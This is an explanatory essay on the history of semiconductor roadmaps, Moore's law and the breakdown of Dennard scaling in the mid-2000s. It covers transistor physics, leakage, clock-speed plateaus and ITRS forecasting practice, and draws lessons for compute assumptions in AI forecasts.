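# Semiconductor roadmaps, the end of Dennard scaling, and what they imply for compute assumptions in AI scenarios

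## Chips, computing trends and the question the precedent raises

A semiconductor roadmap is a set of tables in which the chip industry lays out how small, fast and power-hungry its products should be in each year, up to 15 years ahead. The best known is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the industry published in several editions from the late 1990s to 2016. Its forecasts of how transistors would shrink were fairly accurate, but its forecasts of processor speed were much too high because Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage together makes it faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Computers kept improving by other means. This history matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence, which usually include a projection of future computing power, because the roadmaps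 offer a rare chance to check detailed, long-range hardware forecasts against what happened.

### Transistors, nodes and power

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the wiring between them. A transistor is a switch with two states, on (1) and off (0), and a processor does all its arithmetic and logic by flipping these switches. The gate of a transistor controls the current that runs between two electrodes, the source and the drain. The transistor switches on when the voltage on the gate passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. The supply voltage powers the whole circuit. Leakage is current that flows when the transistor is meant to be off or that seeps through its insulating layer. Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy than larger ones, so chips gain speed and efficiency by packing in more and smaller ones, according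 to *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

A node is one generation of chip manufacturing. Samuel K. Moore explains the arithmetic behind the term in *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article in *IEEE Spectrum*. Each generation typically shrank a chip's features by 30 percent in both length and width. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor took up about half the area, and about twice as many fit on the same amount of silicon.

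The number in a node's name once matched the length of the transistor's gate, which was also about half the spacing of the wires. The match broke down in the mid-1990s. Transistors from the "130-nanometre" node had 70-nanometre gates, and those from Intel's 22-nanometre node, introduced in 2011, had 26-nanometre gates. Paolo Gargini, who led the ITRS, told Samuel Moore that by then the number had "absolutely no meaning". This matters when scoring old roadmaps, because a node can arrive in the forecast year without having the forecast physical dimensions.

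Clock frequency is the number of cycles a processor completes per second. A modern processor runs at a few gigahertz (GHz), or a few billion cycles per second. The maximum frequency depends on the transistors, the wiring, the voltage and how designers divide the work into steps (National Research Council, *The Future of Computing Performance*, 2011).

Chip power, in watts, is the energy a chip uses per second, nearly all of which turns into heat. For the part that comes from switching, the computer scientist William Gropp, in *Lecture 15*, a set of course slides, gives the standard formula:

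$$P = \alpha C F V^2$$

Here α is the share of the time that the circuit is switching, C is its capacitance (roughly, how much charge each switch has to move), F is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. A processor that runs 40 percent faster at the same voltage draws 40 percent more power, but because the voltage is squared, cutting it by about 15 percent cancels that increase. As long as each generation came with a lower voltage, designers could raise the frequency with little extra heat. The formula leaves out leakage, which draws power whether or not the chip is doing any work.

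### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind "Moore's law". Its argument was mainly about cost. Components on one chip share the same silicon and package, so adding more lowers the average cost of each, until larger circuits are defective so often that the average cost rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component at a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975.

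The rate behind these figures was "roughly a factor of two per year". The evidence for it was thin. Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the article's origins, describes a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. Moore was fairly sure of the rate in the short term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why it should not hold for ten years. He also thought that tens of thousands of components on one chip would not overheat, partly because smaller dimensions would allow higher speed for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard of IBM developed that idea into a scaling rule in 1974.

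Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, analysed what had driven the trend. Annual doubling since 1959 implied that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. This was the largest of the three contributions, but it was nearly exhausted. The charge-coupled device, a new kind of memory, already came close to the densest practical packing, and Moore allowed for at most another factor of four from cleverness. He saw no such limit near for chip size or line width. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

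That forecast of a break in the trend was half right. Moore correctly predicted the new rate of one doubling every two years, but he got the timing wrong. Charge-coupled memories failed in the market because natural background radiation disturbed them (Mollick, 2006). The slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, and chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than he had projected. Moore predicted the slowdown, which extrapolating the total alone would have missed, by splitting the overall trend into the factors that multiplied to produce it and considering how much further each could improve.

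### Four quantities under one name

Gropp's slides open with a quiz on what doubles every 18 to 24 months under Moore's law: computer performance, clock speed, the number of transistors on a chip, or one of these at constant cost. People have long confused these. Mollick quotes a business journal that defined the law as chip performance doubling every 18 months, which appears in neither of Moore's papers. Mollick argues that the "law" is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed, which made it look more accurate than any single version was. The economist Kenneth Flamm traces the 18 months to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, a new generation came out about every three years and held four times as many bits as the last, which works out to one doubling every 18 months.

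Four quantities commonly go by the name, and they have had different histories.

**Transistor count** is the measure Moore wrote about. Strictly, "Moore's law" means only that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* adds "with minimal rise in cost", which echoes the 1965 argument, but a doubling of the count does not by itself determine price, speed or power. Growth stayed close to the stated pace for decades. Samuel Moore estimates that the count rose about 15 million times between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 2020, or one doubling every two years and a few weeks. Linear dimensions shrank about a thousandfold over the same period, which accounts for a factor of a million, and larger chips and tighter layouts must have supplied the rest. The pace has since slowed. The preprint *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang,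 2022) puts the current doubling time of transistor density at more than three years.

**Clock frequency** rose exponentially for decades, then stalled in the mid-2000s, though transistors kept shrinking. Gropp puts the practical limit at around 4 GHz from 2006 on.

**Single-core performance** is how fast one processor core runs a single program. The National Research Council breaks it into three parts: the number of instructions the program needs, the instructions the core completes per cycle, and the cycles per second, or frequency. The running time is the first divided by the product of the other two. The Council warned that the press and the industry's marketing had misleadingly used frequency alone as a measure of performance. Peak figures can also mislead. Intel's Pentium could in principle complete four instructions per cycle, but sophisticated cores of that kind averaged slightly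 more than one on many real programs. The Council found that single-core performance on standard test programs improved by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards, chiefly because clock frequency had stopped rising.

Buyers care about **computation per dollar**. The National Research Council estimated that computers became about 10,000 times faster, for the same price or less, between 1980 and the time of its report. Computation per dollar can rise in several ways, including faster transistors, more processors working in parallel, hardware specialised for one kind of task, and cheaper manufacturing. It can therefore keep growing after one of these stops providing gains.

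People conflated the four because for a long time they moved together. In the usual account, which Zhang gives, each chip generation before 2005 raised frequency by about 40 percent, and the extra transistors went into better designs that added another 41 percent or so to performance. Since 1.4 × 1.41 is very nearly 2, performance doubled when the number of transistors did. Whether somebody meant transistors or performance by Moore's law therefore made little practical difference until 2005, but a large one afterward.

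### Growth rates and doubling times

Some authors give yearly growth and others a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. For growth of 50 percent a year, *g* is 0.5 and *T* is 0.693 / 0.405, or 1.7 years. Doubling times that look much alike lead to very different places:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
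|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 3 years | 26% | 10 times |

After a decade, doubling every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, gives a result three times as large as doubling every two years, Moore's own figure. Careful sources also use different growth rates. Zhang says processor performance grew a thousandfold in the 20 years before 2005, which is 41 percent a year. The National Research Council's "more than 50 percent" for nearly the same period would give over 3,000 times in 20 years. Both are rounded descriptions of the same historical curve. CSET equates a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of processor improvement driven by Moore's law, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years. Anyone who extends "the Moore's law trend" for two decades should first say which growth rate they mean.

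### Compute in AI scenarios

Computation in AI is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, but the notation is easy to misread because many computer scientists write "flops" for the rate. For example, *Opportunities and Challenges for Next Generation Computing* (Hager, Hill and Yelick, 2015) uses "1 Pflop" for 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The paper also notes that a Cray 2 supercomputer of the 1980s performed nearly 2 billion operations per second on almost 200 kilowatts, and that by 2015 a pocket-sized device could match that speed on less than 10 watts.

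Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data. A machine that sustains 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Price-performance is computation per unit of money, usually measured in operations per second per dollar of hardware. If that machine cost $50,000, its price-performance would be 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar. Training compute and price-performance can grow at quite different rates. Suppose price-performance doubles every two years, a gain of 41 percent a year, and a developer also spends 50 percent more on hardware each year. The developer's computing power then more than doubles annually, and over half of that growth comes from the increased spending.

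An AI scenario describes, in prose or equations, what AI systems might be able to do and by when, and what would follow for the economy, security or safety. Nearly every scenario needs a compute assumption, a figure for how much computation will be available and at what price, because developers have improved their systems largely by training them with more computation, and running them at scale takes still more. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes specialised chips as the most important physical input to both training and running AI systems. CSET estimated in 2020 that doing the same work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026. Scenario writers cannot look up how much compute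 will be available in 2030, and the obvious substitute is to extend a past growth rate as a smooth curve.

The roadmaps were also based on more than past growth rates. People inside the chip industry wrote them and revised them regularly, and chip makers and suppliers used them as a common goal. Yet roadmap figures from 2006, in a chart that Gropp reproduces, pointed to clock speeds of 20 GHz by 2012. By then, processors had been stuck at 4 GHz or less for years. If forecasters this well organised could miss a break in a central hardware trend, how far should anyone trust a forecast of smooth growth in compute?

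## Dennard scaling and why it failed

The clock-speed forecasts depended on supply voltage continuing to fall, but it nearly stopped falling in the early 2000s. In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out the rule that called for a falling voltage. They described its main weakness in the paper that presented it.

### Deriving the rule

Dale Critchlow, who ran the department where Dennard worked, describes the origin of Dennard scaling in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999), his introduction to a reprint of the 1974 paper. In 1970, IBM wanted a memory chip that cost about a thousandth as much per bit as the main memory of the day. That meant shrinking transistors fivefold, cutting the length of the channel (the path between source and drain) from about 5 micrometres to about 1. Critchlow and Dennard chose to shrink a transistor they already understood, keeping the electric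 field inside it constant so that the smaller version would be no less reliable. A few days later, Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had worked out the scaling theory.

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes how to shrink a MOSFET, the standard kind of transistor, by a factor *S*. The method divides every dimension by *S*, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, and every voltage by *S*, including the threshold voltage. It also increases the concentration of doping atoms by a factor of *S*. These atoms are the impurities that set how silicon conducts. The electric field stays the same because it is voltage divided by distance, and both shrink by the same factor.

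The rest is arithmetic on the power formula, *CV²F* for each switching gate:

- Capacitance *C* is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by *S*² and thickness by *S*, so *C* falls by *S*.
- The current through the transistor also falls by *S*. The time needed to charge the next gate is *CV* divided by the current, so it falls by *S* too, and frequency *F* can rise by *S*.
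- Each gate takes up 1/*S*² of its former area *A*.

Power per unit of area after the shrink is therefore

$$\frac{(C/S)\,(V/S)^2\,(SF)}{A/S^2} = \frac{CV^2F}{A}$$

which is what it was before. For one node, *S* is about 1.4. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage to about 0.5, and frequency rises to 1.4, so each gate draws 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half the power. Twice as many gates fit in the same area. However many more circuits a chip held, Dennard and his co-authors wrote, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

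They also built the transistors, one set with an insulator 100 nanometres thick, typical of commercial devices, and the other with an insulator 20 nanometres thick. When they plotted the small device's current and voltage on axes shrunk by a factor of five, its curves nearly coincided with those of the large device. They attributed the exact match in current partly to luck, because they did not know the channel length precisely. Better measurements showed electrons moving about 10 percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon. When Dennard presented the early results at a conference in 1972, much of the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre insulator. Many engineers then thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit.

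Wires and the leakage from switched-off transistors did not scale. A wire's cross-section shrinks by *S*² but its length only by *S*, so its resistance rises. Signals take as long to travel along it as before, while the transistors at each end get faster. Designers managed this for decades with wider power lines and extra layers of wiring. Leakage eventually stopped the voltage from falling.

### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

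Suppose the dimensions shrink by 1.4 but the voltage stays where it is. Capacitance per gate still falls to 0.7. If frequency still rises 1.4 times, the two changes cancel and each gate draws as much power as before. Twice as many gates in the same area then means twice the power density. If designers freeze the frequency, each gate draws 0.7 of its former power, and density rises 1.4 times. After three nodes the cases are far apart:

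| Power density, relative to the start | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls with size, frequency rises 1.4 times per node | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voltage fixed, frequency rises 1.4 times per node | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Voltage fixed, frequency frozen | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

If a 100-watt processor stayed the same size and was filled with more transistors at each node, after three nodes it would draw 800 watts in the second case and 280 watts in the third. Keeping the clock speed fixed is therefore not enough to hold power steady. Designers also have to lower the voltage a little, switch less of the chip at once, or make the chip smaller.

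Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, reached the same numbers 32 years after Dennard's original paper, calculating that power density would rise fourfold in two generations at constant voltage. Critchlow and a table in Kogge's (2011) lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, give a steeper rise of *S*³, or 2.8 times per node. The figures differ because they assume different increases in clock speed. At a fixed voltage, the field inside a smaller transistor is stronger, and in the ideal case the transistor switches *S*² times faster. In his table, Kogge assumes that the clock speeds up by the same factor, but in his account of what happened in 2004 he assumes a rise of *S* and arrives at a doubling per node. The doubling is the better guide because, as Critchlow points out, real transistors gained much less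 speed than the ideal case predicts. Electrons in silicon have a top speed that a stronger field cannot raise.

Gains in energy efficiency also shrank. Under the original rule, each node provides twice as many gates running 1.4 times as fast on the same power, so switching per watt increases 2.8 times. At fixed voltage, it increases only 1.4 times, because of lower capacitance. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said performance per watt improved 2.8 times per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3 times afterwards, close to the calculated values.

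### How closely the industry followed the rule

Chip makers followed Dennard's scaling rules for less time than their reputation suggests. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM, plots the voltage, power and feature size of microprocessors from the mid-1980s. The supply voltage stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s. Critchlow attributes this to compatibility, because other chips ran on 5 volts, customers had invested heavily in them, and systems and marketing people resisted a change.

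Power consumption became a problem, and the industry solved it by moving from nMOS to CMOS circuits. Most chips of the late 1970s used nMOS, in which current flows through many gates even when nothing is switching. CMOS nearly eliminates that idle current, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. The change let the industry keep running chips at 5 volts for several more years.

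From the 0.5-micrometre generation, voltage began to fall in proportion to size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. It was 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres, 2.5 at 0.25 and 1.3 at 0.13. This proportional scaling stopped at the 130-nanometre node, which Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* dates to July 2001, so the rule in its strict form described practice for about seven years. Over longer periods, voltage fell more slowly than dimensions, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar fit it to the square root of channel length.

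Power density was rising even in those seven years. Designers were doubling the clock frequency with each generation, although transistors were getting only about 1.4 times faster. The rest of the gain came from better circuits and from splitting each instruction into shorter steps, so that each clock cycle did less work. Even with voltage falling as Dennard prescribed, doubling the clock multiplies power density by 1.4 at every node. Horowitz and colleagues report a thirtyfold increase over the roughly twenty years they plot. By the time voltage stopped falling, chip makers had already used up most of the increase in power density that affordable cooling allowed.

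### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. If designers lower only the supply voltage, the circuit slows down. To maintain speed, they must also lower the threshold voltage, which makes the transistor leak more current when it is off.

A transistor that is off has an energy barrier between source and drain. Electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and at any temperature above absolute zero a few have enough to get over the barrier. The number that do falls off exponentially with the barrier's height, and a lower threshold voltage means a lower barrier in the off state. Engineers call the resulting current subthreshold leakage:

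$$I_{\text{off}} \propto e^{-qV_t/(nkT)}$$

Here *V<sub>t</sub>* is the threshold voltage, *T* the absolute temperature, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *q* the charge of an electron. The number *n* measures how imperfectly the gate controls the barrier and cannot go below 1 in a transistor of this kind. At room temperature *kT/q* is about 26 millivolts, so with a perfect gate, leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold. In a real transistor on a hot chip, the figure is roughly 80 to 100 millivolts. Horowitz and colleagues give about 160 millivolts for a hundredfold change in leakage, and Dennard's 2006 paper gives 100 millivolts for a tenfold change at high operating temperature. Shrinking the transistor can change these figures only through *n*, because *kT/q* depends only on temperature.

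For decades this did not matter, because thresholds were so high. The commercial transistor that Dennard's group started from had a threshold of about 2 volts. At 100 millivolts per factor of ten, its subthreshold leakage would by the formula be 20 orders of magnitude below the current at threshold, which is negligible. For a 90-nanometre circuit on a 1-volt supply, Horowitz and colleagues calculate a best threshold of 0.18 volts, which puts leakage less than two orders of magnitude below the current at threshold. One more step of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold to 0.13 volts and roughly triple the leakage of each transistor, while doubling the number of transistors in the same area.

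Lowering the supply voltage reduces switching energy roughly with the square of the voltage, but maintaining speed then requires a lower threshold voltage, which increases leakage exponentially. Total power for a given performance therefore reaches a minimum, beyond which lowering both voltages increases it. This minimum, rather than any particular voltage, limited how far the supply could usefully fall. Horowitz and colleagues put the minimum where leakage is about 30 percent of active power. They describe the large rise in leakage in those years as deliberate, because designers accepted it to reduce total power. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, high-performance chips reached the minimum at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts.

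Temperature is the only quantity left to change in the exponent. In 1974, Dennard and colleagues considered dividing the absolute temperature by *S* as well, which would make leakage scale like everything else. Starting from room temperature, one node would take the chip to about −60 °C and three nodes to about −170 °C. They rejected the idea because electrons move more freely in cold silicon, so the scaling of the current would no longer hold. A later IBM project tested transistors at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and Dennard's 2006 paper still lists low-temperature operation as a possible way forward.

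Manufacturing variation made matters worse. In 2006, leakage varied by a factor of ten between chips of the same design, which corresponds to a spread of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage. Designers had to set the threshold high enough for the leakiest chips to pass, then raise the supply voltage to recover the lost speed. Dennard and colleagues estimated that a chip without this spread could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy.

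### The gate insulator and what high-k materials fixed

The rule also requires a thinner insulator at every node. The layer shrank from 100 nanometres in ordinary chips of the early 1970s to a little over 1 nanometre by the mid-2000s, or about four atomic layers by Kogge's count. Electrons pass through a layer that thin by quantum tunnelling, and the leakage current rises steeply as the layer gets thinner. Unlike subthreshold leakage, this current flows through the insulator instead of along the channel beneath it, and it depends far more on thickness than on temperature.

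Tunneling through the gate insulator could be reduced by changing the insulator's material. The gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant (usually written *k*) divided by its thickness. A material with five times the dielectric constant of silicon dioxide can be five times as thick and give the same control, and very little current tunnels through the thicker layer. In 2006 Dennard, Cai and Kumar thought that thinning was over unless such a "high-k" material succeeded. Intel put one into production the following year, and Kogge credits these materials with allowing the effective thickness, measured by capacitance, to keep shrinking.

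They did little for the supply voltage. Better gate control brings *n* closer to 1, so a tenfold reduction in subthreshold leakage might take 80 millivolts instead of 100. This helps, but the figure cannot fall below 60 millivolts at room temperature. On Kogge's fit, supply voltage fell about 20 percent per node before 2004 and about 7 percent per node afterward, while Dennard's rule requires 30 percent.

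### Early warnings

None of this surprised specialists. In a passage on the off current, the 1974 paper concludes that for devices working at room temperature and above "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". The paper raises this as a concern for memory chips, which store each bit as a small charge that leaks away.

By 1995 the worry had spread to processors. In a guideline for the next ten years, Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi predicted that lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage would bring "a substantial rise in standby power" (Davari 1995). The guideline lowered the supply from 2.5 volts to 1 volt by either of two routes. One was optimised for speed and let power density rise fourfold, while the other gave up some speed for much lower power and stayed close to Dennard's original rule. They expected designers to trade away some performance or change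 their methods, and they treated leakage as manageable until about 2004. Their timing was excellent, though they were predicting more that the problem could wait until then than that it would be solved by then.

*MOS Scaling* (1998), an article in Intel's technical journal, called the trends of the previous decade "extremely difficult if not impossible to maintain" without new methods of improving transistors. Critchlow wrote in 1999 that the threshold voltage does not scale well at voltages below about 1.5 volts, and the newest chips in development already ran at 1.8 volts. At a large industry conference in 2001, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger spoke of "fundamental power limitations" on the usual ways of making processors faster (Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*).

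Intel nevertheless went on planning faster-clocked processors for another three years, partly because warnings about limits had a poor record too. The engineers who laughed in 1972 were wrong about insulator thickness by a factor of nearly 100. Power consumption had looked like a crisis in the 1980s, and the switch to CMOS had ended it. Horowitz and colleagues write that for 30 years designers could count on new technology to rescue a project that missed its targets for power or speed. Engineers knew from the physics that subthreshold leakage would matter at around 1 volt, but they couldn't know whether somebody would find a way round it in time, as had happened with the insulator. The correct warnings are also easy to pick out in hindsight, and nobody has counted how many equally confident ones were wrong.

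### The break in products

Intel's 80386 ran at 16 megahertz in October 1985 and the first Pentium at 66 megahertz in March 1993, according to Kyu. Clock speed therefore doubled about every three and a half years. It then rose by a factor of about 60 in twelve years, doubling every two years, to reach just under 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s. Growth was fastest shortly before it ended, so anyone who extrapolated from the 1990s started from an unusually fast period.

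In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 desktop processor, and Jayhawk, the server version. Both were high-frequency designs that consumed too much power. Intel turned to chips with several cores. In December 2006 Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD wrote on a slide about voltage that "Scaling doesn't bail us out any more". He also showed a chart in which the past decade's frequency increases "have leveled off" below 4 gigahertz (Naffziger, in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*).

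Complete figures for power by year are harder to come by than clock speeds. The last nMOS chips drew over 10 watts, and CMOS cut that to a fraction. An AMD server processor in Naffziger's 2006 slides drew about 95 watts at 2.6 gigahertz and 1.40 volts. The same chip could also run at lower settings:

| Clock | Supply voltage | Power | Power predicted from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 GHz | 1.40 V | about 95 W | (starting point) |
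| 2.0 GHz | 1.25 V | about 65 W | 58 W |
| 1.8 GHz | 1.20 V | about 55 W | 48 W |
| 1.0 GHz | 1.10 V | about 32 W | 23 W |

The last column scales the 95-watt figure by *CV²F*, as if all of it were switching power. Actual consumption falls less than that at every setting, and the gap is widest at the slowest clock, as expected if part of the power is leakage. The table also shows why chip makers lost interest in the last few hundred megahertz. Lowering the clock by 23 percent, from 2.6 to 2.0 gigahertz, reduces power by 32 percent.

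The end of Dennard scaling explains only part of the plateau. Frequency had been doubling each generation, with a factor of about 1.4 coming from faster transistors and another 1.4 from circuit design, including the shorter steps. The gains from shortening the steps were running out independently of Dennard scaling, because each extra step adds circuitry and switching. Naffziger shows the industry moving back from the very short steps of Intel's 2000 and 2004 designs to more moderate ones in 2006, with roughly double the power efficiency. Even if voltages had kept falling, frequency growth would probably have slowed to about 1.4 times per node.

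### Why sources give different dates

Writers date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2007, and some of the evidence points earlier still. They are mostly describing different events. Kyu's dates for the first processors at each node put those events in order:

| Event | Node | Year | Source for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage slows in the fastest processors | 180 nm | 1999 | Horowitz and colleagues |
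| Supply voltage slows in other chips | 130 nm | 2001 | Horowitz and colleagues |
| Voltage flattens with cooling already at its limit | 90 nm | 2004 | Kogge |
| Thinning of the gate insulator slows | 65 nm | 2006 | Kogge |
| Clock plateau plain across the industry's products | – | 2006 | Naffziger |

Kogge's slides give two dates for the change in voltage. In his own account, the voltage flattened in 2004, at 90 nanometres, but a slide he borrowed from a textbook shows its decline slowing from 65 nanometres, in 2006. A date of 2007 fits the arrival of high-k insulators and the ITRS's cut to its clock forecasts that year. For clock frequency, 2004 is the most useful date because Intel gave up its high-frequency designs then. The voltage had begun to depart from Dennard's rule three to five years earlier, though in 1999 the departure would have shown up in only one data point.

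## What a number in a roadmap claims: target or forecast

The 2007 edition of the ITRS showed clock speeds rising by 8 percent a year, three years after Intel had given up its high-frequency designs. Its contributors could see that processors were no longer getting much faster, but they kept some growth in the tables because they worried that projecting none would harm the industry's research. This makes it harder to score the roadmap as a forecast, because they were also trying to influence the outcome.

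### Who wrote the roadmaps

The roadmaps grew out of American worry about Japanese competition. In 1987, 14 US chip makers founded Sematech, a research consortium, and Congress authorised $100 million a year to support it. In 1991, a White House conference drew up Micro Tech 2000, a plan to reach a 0.12-micrometre manufacturing process by the year 2000. Many in the industry thought its goals unachievable and too expensive, according to *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a dissertation on the industry's joint institutions. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, took over the planning in 1992, with Gordon Moore as the first chairman of its technology committee. The SIA produced the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1992, 1994 and 1997, each time looking 15 years ahead.

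In April 1998 the SIA invited the trade associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The five associations issued a revision of the 1997 tables that year and the first full international edition in 1999. The official reason was that the industry had become global. *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (Schubert 2007), a sociological study based on interviews, quotes a chip-company manager who gave a blunter reason. After seeing presentations in Japan on how the American roadmap was wrong, the manager decided that the best way to be right was to bring the critics into the process.

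839 volunteers in 12 specialised working groups contributed to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001). Of these, 445 worked for chip makers, 185 for their suppliers and 193 for universities, research institutes or consortia. New editions came out in odd years and smaller updates in even years (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). Andrew Kahng, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, led the working group on chip design and has written unusually frankly about how the roadmap arrived at its numbers.

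By 2013 the ITRS had 16 working groups and well over 1,000 contributors, but leading companies were opting out more often because they did not want to share competitive data. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a paper by Kahng from that year, complains that his students had to "predict" designs that companies had already developed. The last ITRS came out in 2016. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), again with a 15-year horizon.

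### How a number got into the tables

A central committee with two to four members from each region set the date of each node in its summary tables. The working groups modeled their own tables on these and could tie each row to a "driver" row in the summary. If the committee moved the driver forward by a year, the rows tied to it moved too by default in the first draft of the next edition, so one changed date could shift many figures before any specialist had rechecked them.

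The committee also used the summary tables to push the working groups, which tended to be cautious about their own fields. The 2001 ITRS called the tables a "top-down business incentive" to balance that caution. The most prominent figures in the roadmap were therefore deliberately more ambitious than those the specialists would have chosen.

The ambition came from an economic premise. The summary paper *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002) assumes that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by 25 percent a year, which makes a function about 75 times cheaper over 15 years. This rate was not derived from the state of the technology. The technical tables listed what the industry would have to be able to do to sustain it.

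A technology counted as in production once the first two companies were making 10,000 parts a month with it. The dates in the tables therefore applied only to the leading companies, while most of the world's factories were using older processes.

### Two readings of the same cell

A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, while a target states what engineers must achieve for a trend to continue. The same number can be either. For memory chips, the 2001 tables give a half-pitch (half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines) of 130 nanometres in 2001 and 22 nanometres in 2016. The 2016 figure would be wrong as a forecast if the leading manufacturers were still at 30 nanometres that year. It would still be correct as a target, because five shrinks to 0.7 times the previous size, one every three years, take 130 nanometres to 22. A target therefore has no probability attached,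 and anyone who plans around one, whether a transistor size or an AI company's announced data centre, has to estimate separately how likely it is to be met.

The ITRS fits neither definition cleanly. Its 2001 foreword said the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years, and the introduction described the roadmap as "forecasting the earliest introduction" of new technologies. Yet the tables were headed "technology requirements", and the committee wrote that it had put them together "in the spirit of a challenge". A note under one table combined the two, calling the figures "current best estimates of introduction timing for specific technology requirements". Kahng's 2002 slides list "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the project's tensions, along with competition between the participants, but do not resolve it.

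Garcia (1997) treats a roadmap's numbers as targets in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, a Sandia National Laboratories report on the SIA's process. Her definition of a roadmap includes an industry's common performance targets, the alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a shared path for research, but not forecasting accuracy.

In practice, the near-term columns were closer to forecasts than the long-term ones. The 2001 edition gave yearly figures up to 2007, and then only for 2010, 2013 and 2016. Manufacturers had at least begun to develop many of the solutions needed to meet the near-term figures. The committee suggested reading the long-term part as a "challenge" to deliver one node every three years. Kahng thought extrapolation was a constant temptation. He compared the earlier roadmaps to a car whose drivers looked mostly in the rear-view mirror, with Moore's law as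 the destination.

### Red bricks

The roadmap did use colours to mark doubt about whether its requirements could be met. In the 2001 tables, white meant that manufacturers knew a solution and were optimising it, yellow meant that they knew a solution, and red meant that nobody knew one suitable for manufacturing. Contributors called a red requirement a "red brick". By 2005 the tables had four grades instead of three.

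The committee warned in 2001 that some readers were ignoring the colours and treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation", which it called a serious mistake. It also explained that red covered two situations. In some cases, the contributors agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but they had little confidence in any solution proposed at the time. In others, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, either because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end.

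This was a defect in the color code, which used the same red for both situations. A reader could not tell whether the people who filled in a cell thought the industry would probably reach the value somehow or thought it would not. In the second case, the value cannot count as a forecast, because they expected it to be false.

Much of the roadmap was also red. The foreword acknowledged that the red began within five years of publication in most cases, and Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* repeated this the next year. If rows stay red after that point, as one would expect, then about two thirds of a 15-year row had no known solution. The most famous example was the "red brick wall" that the 1999 edition placed at 100 nanometres.

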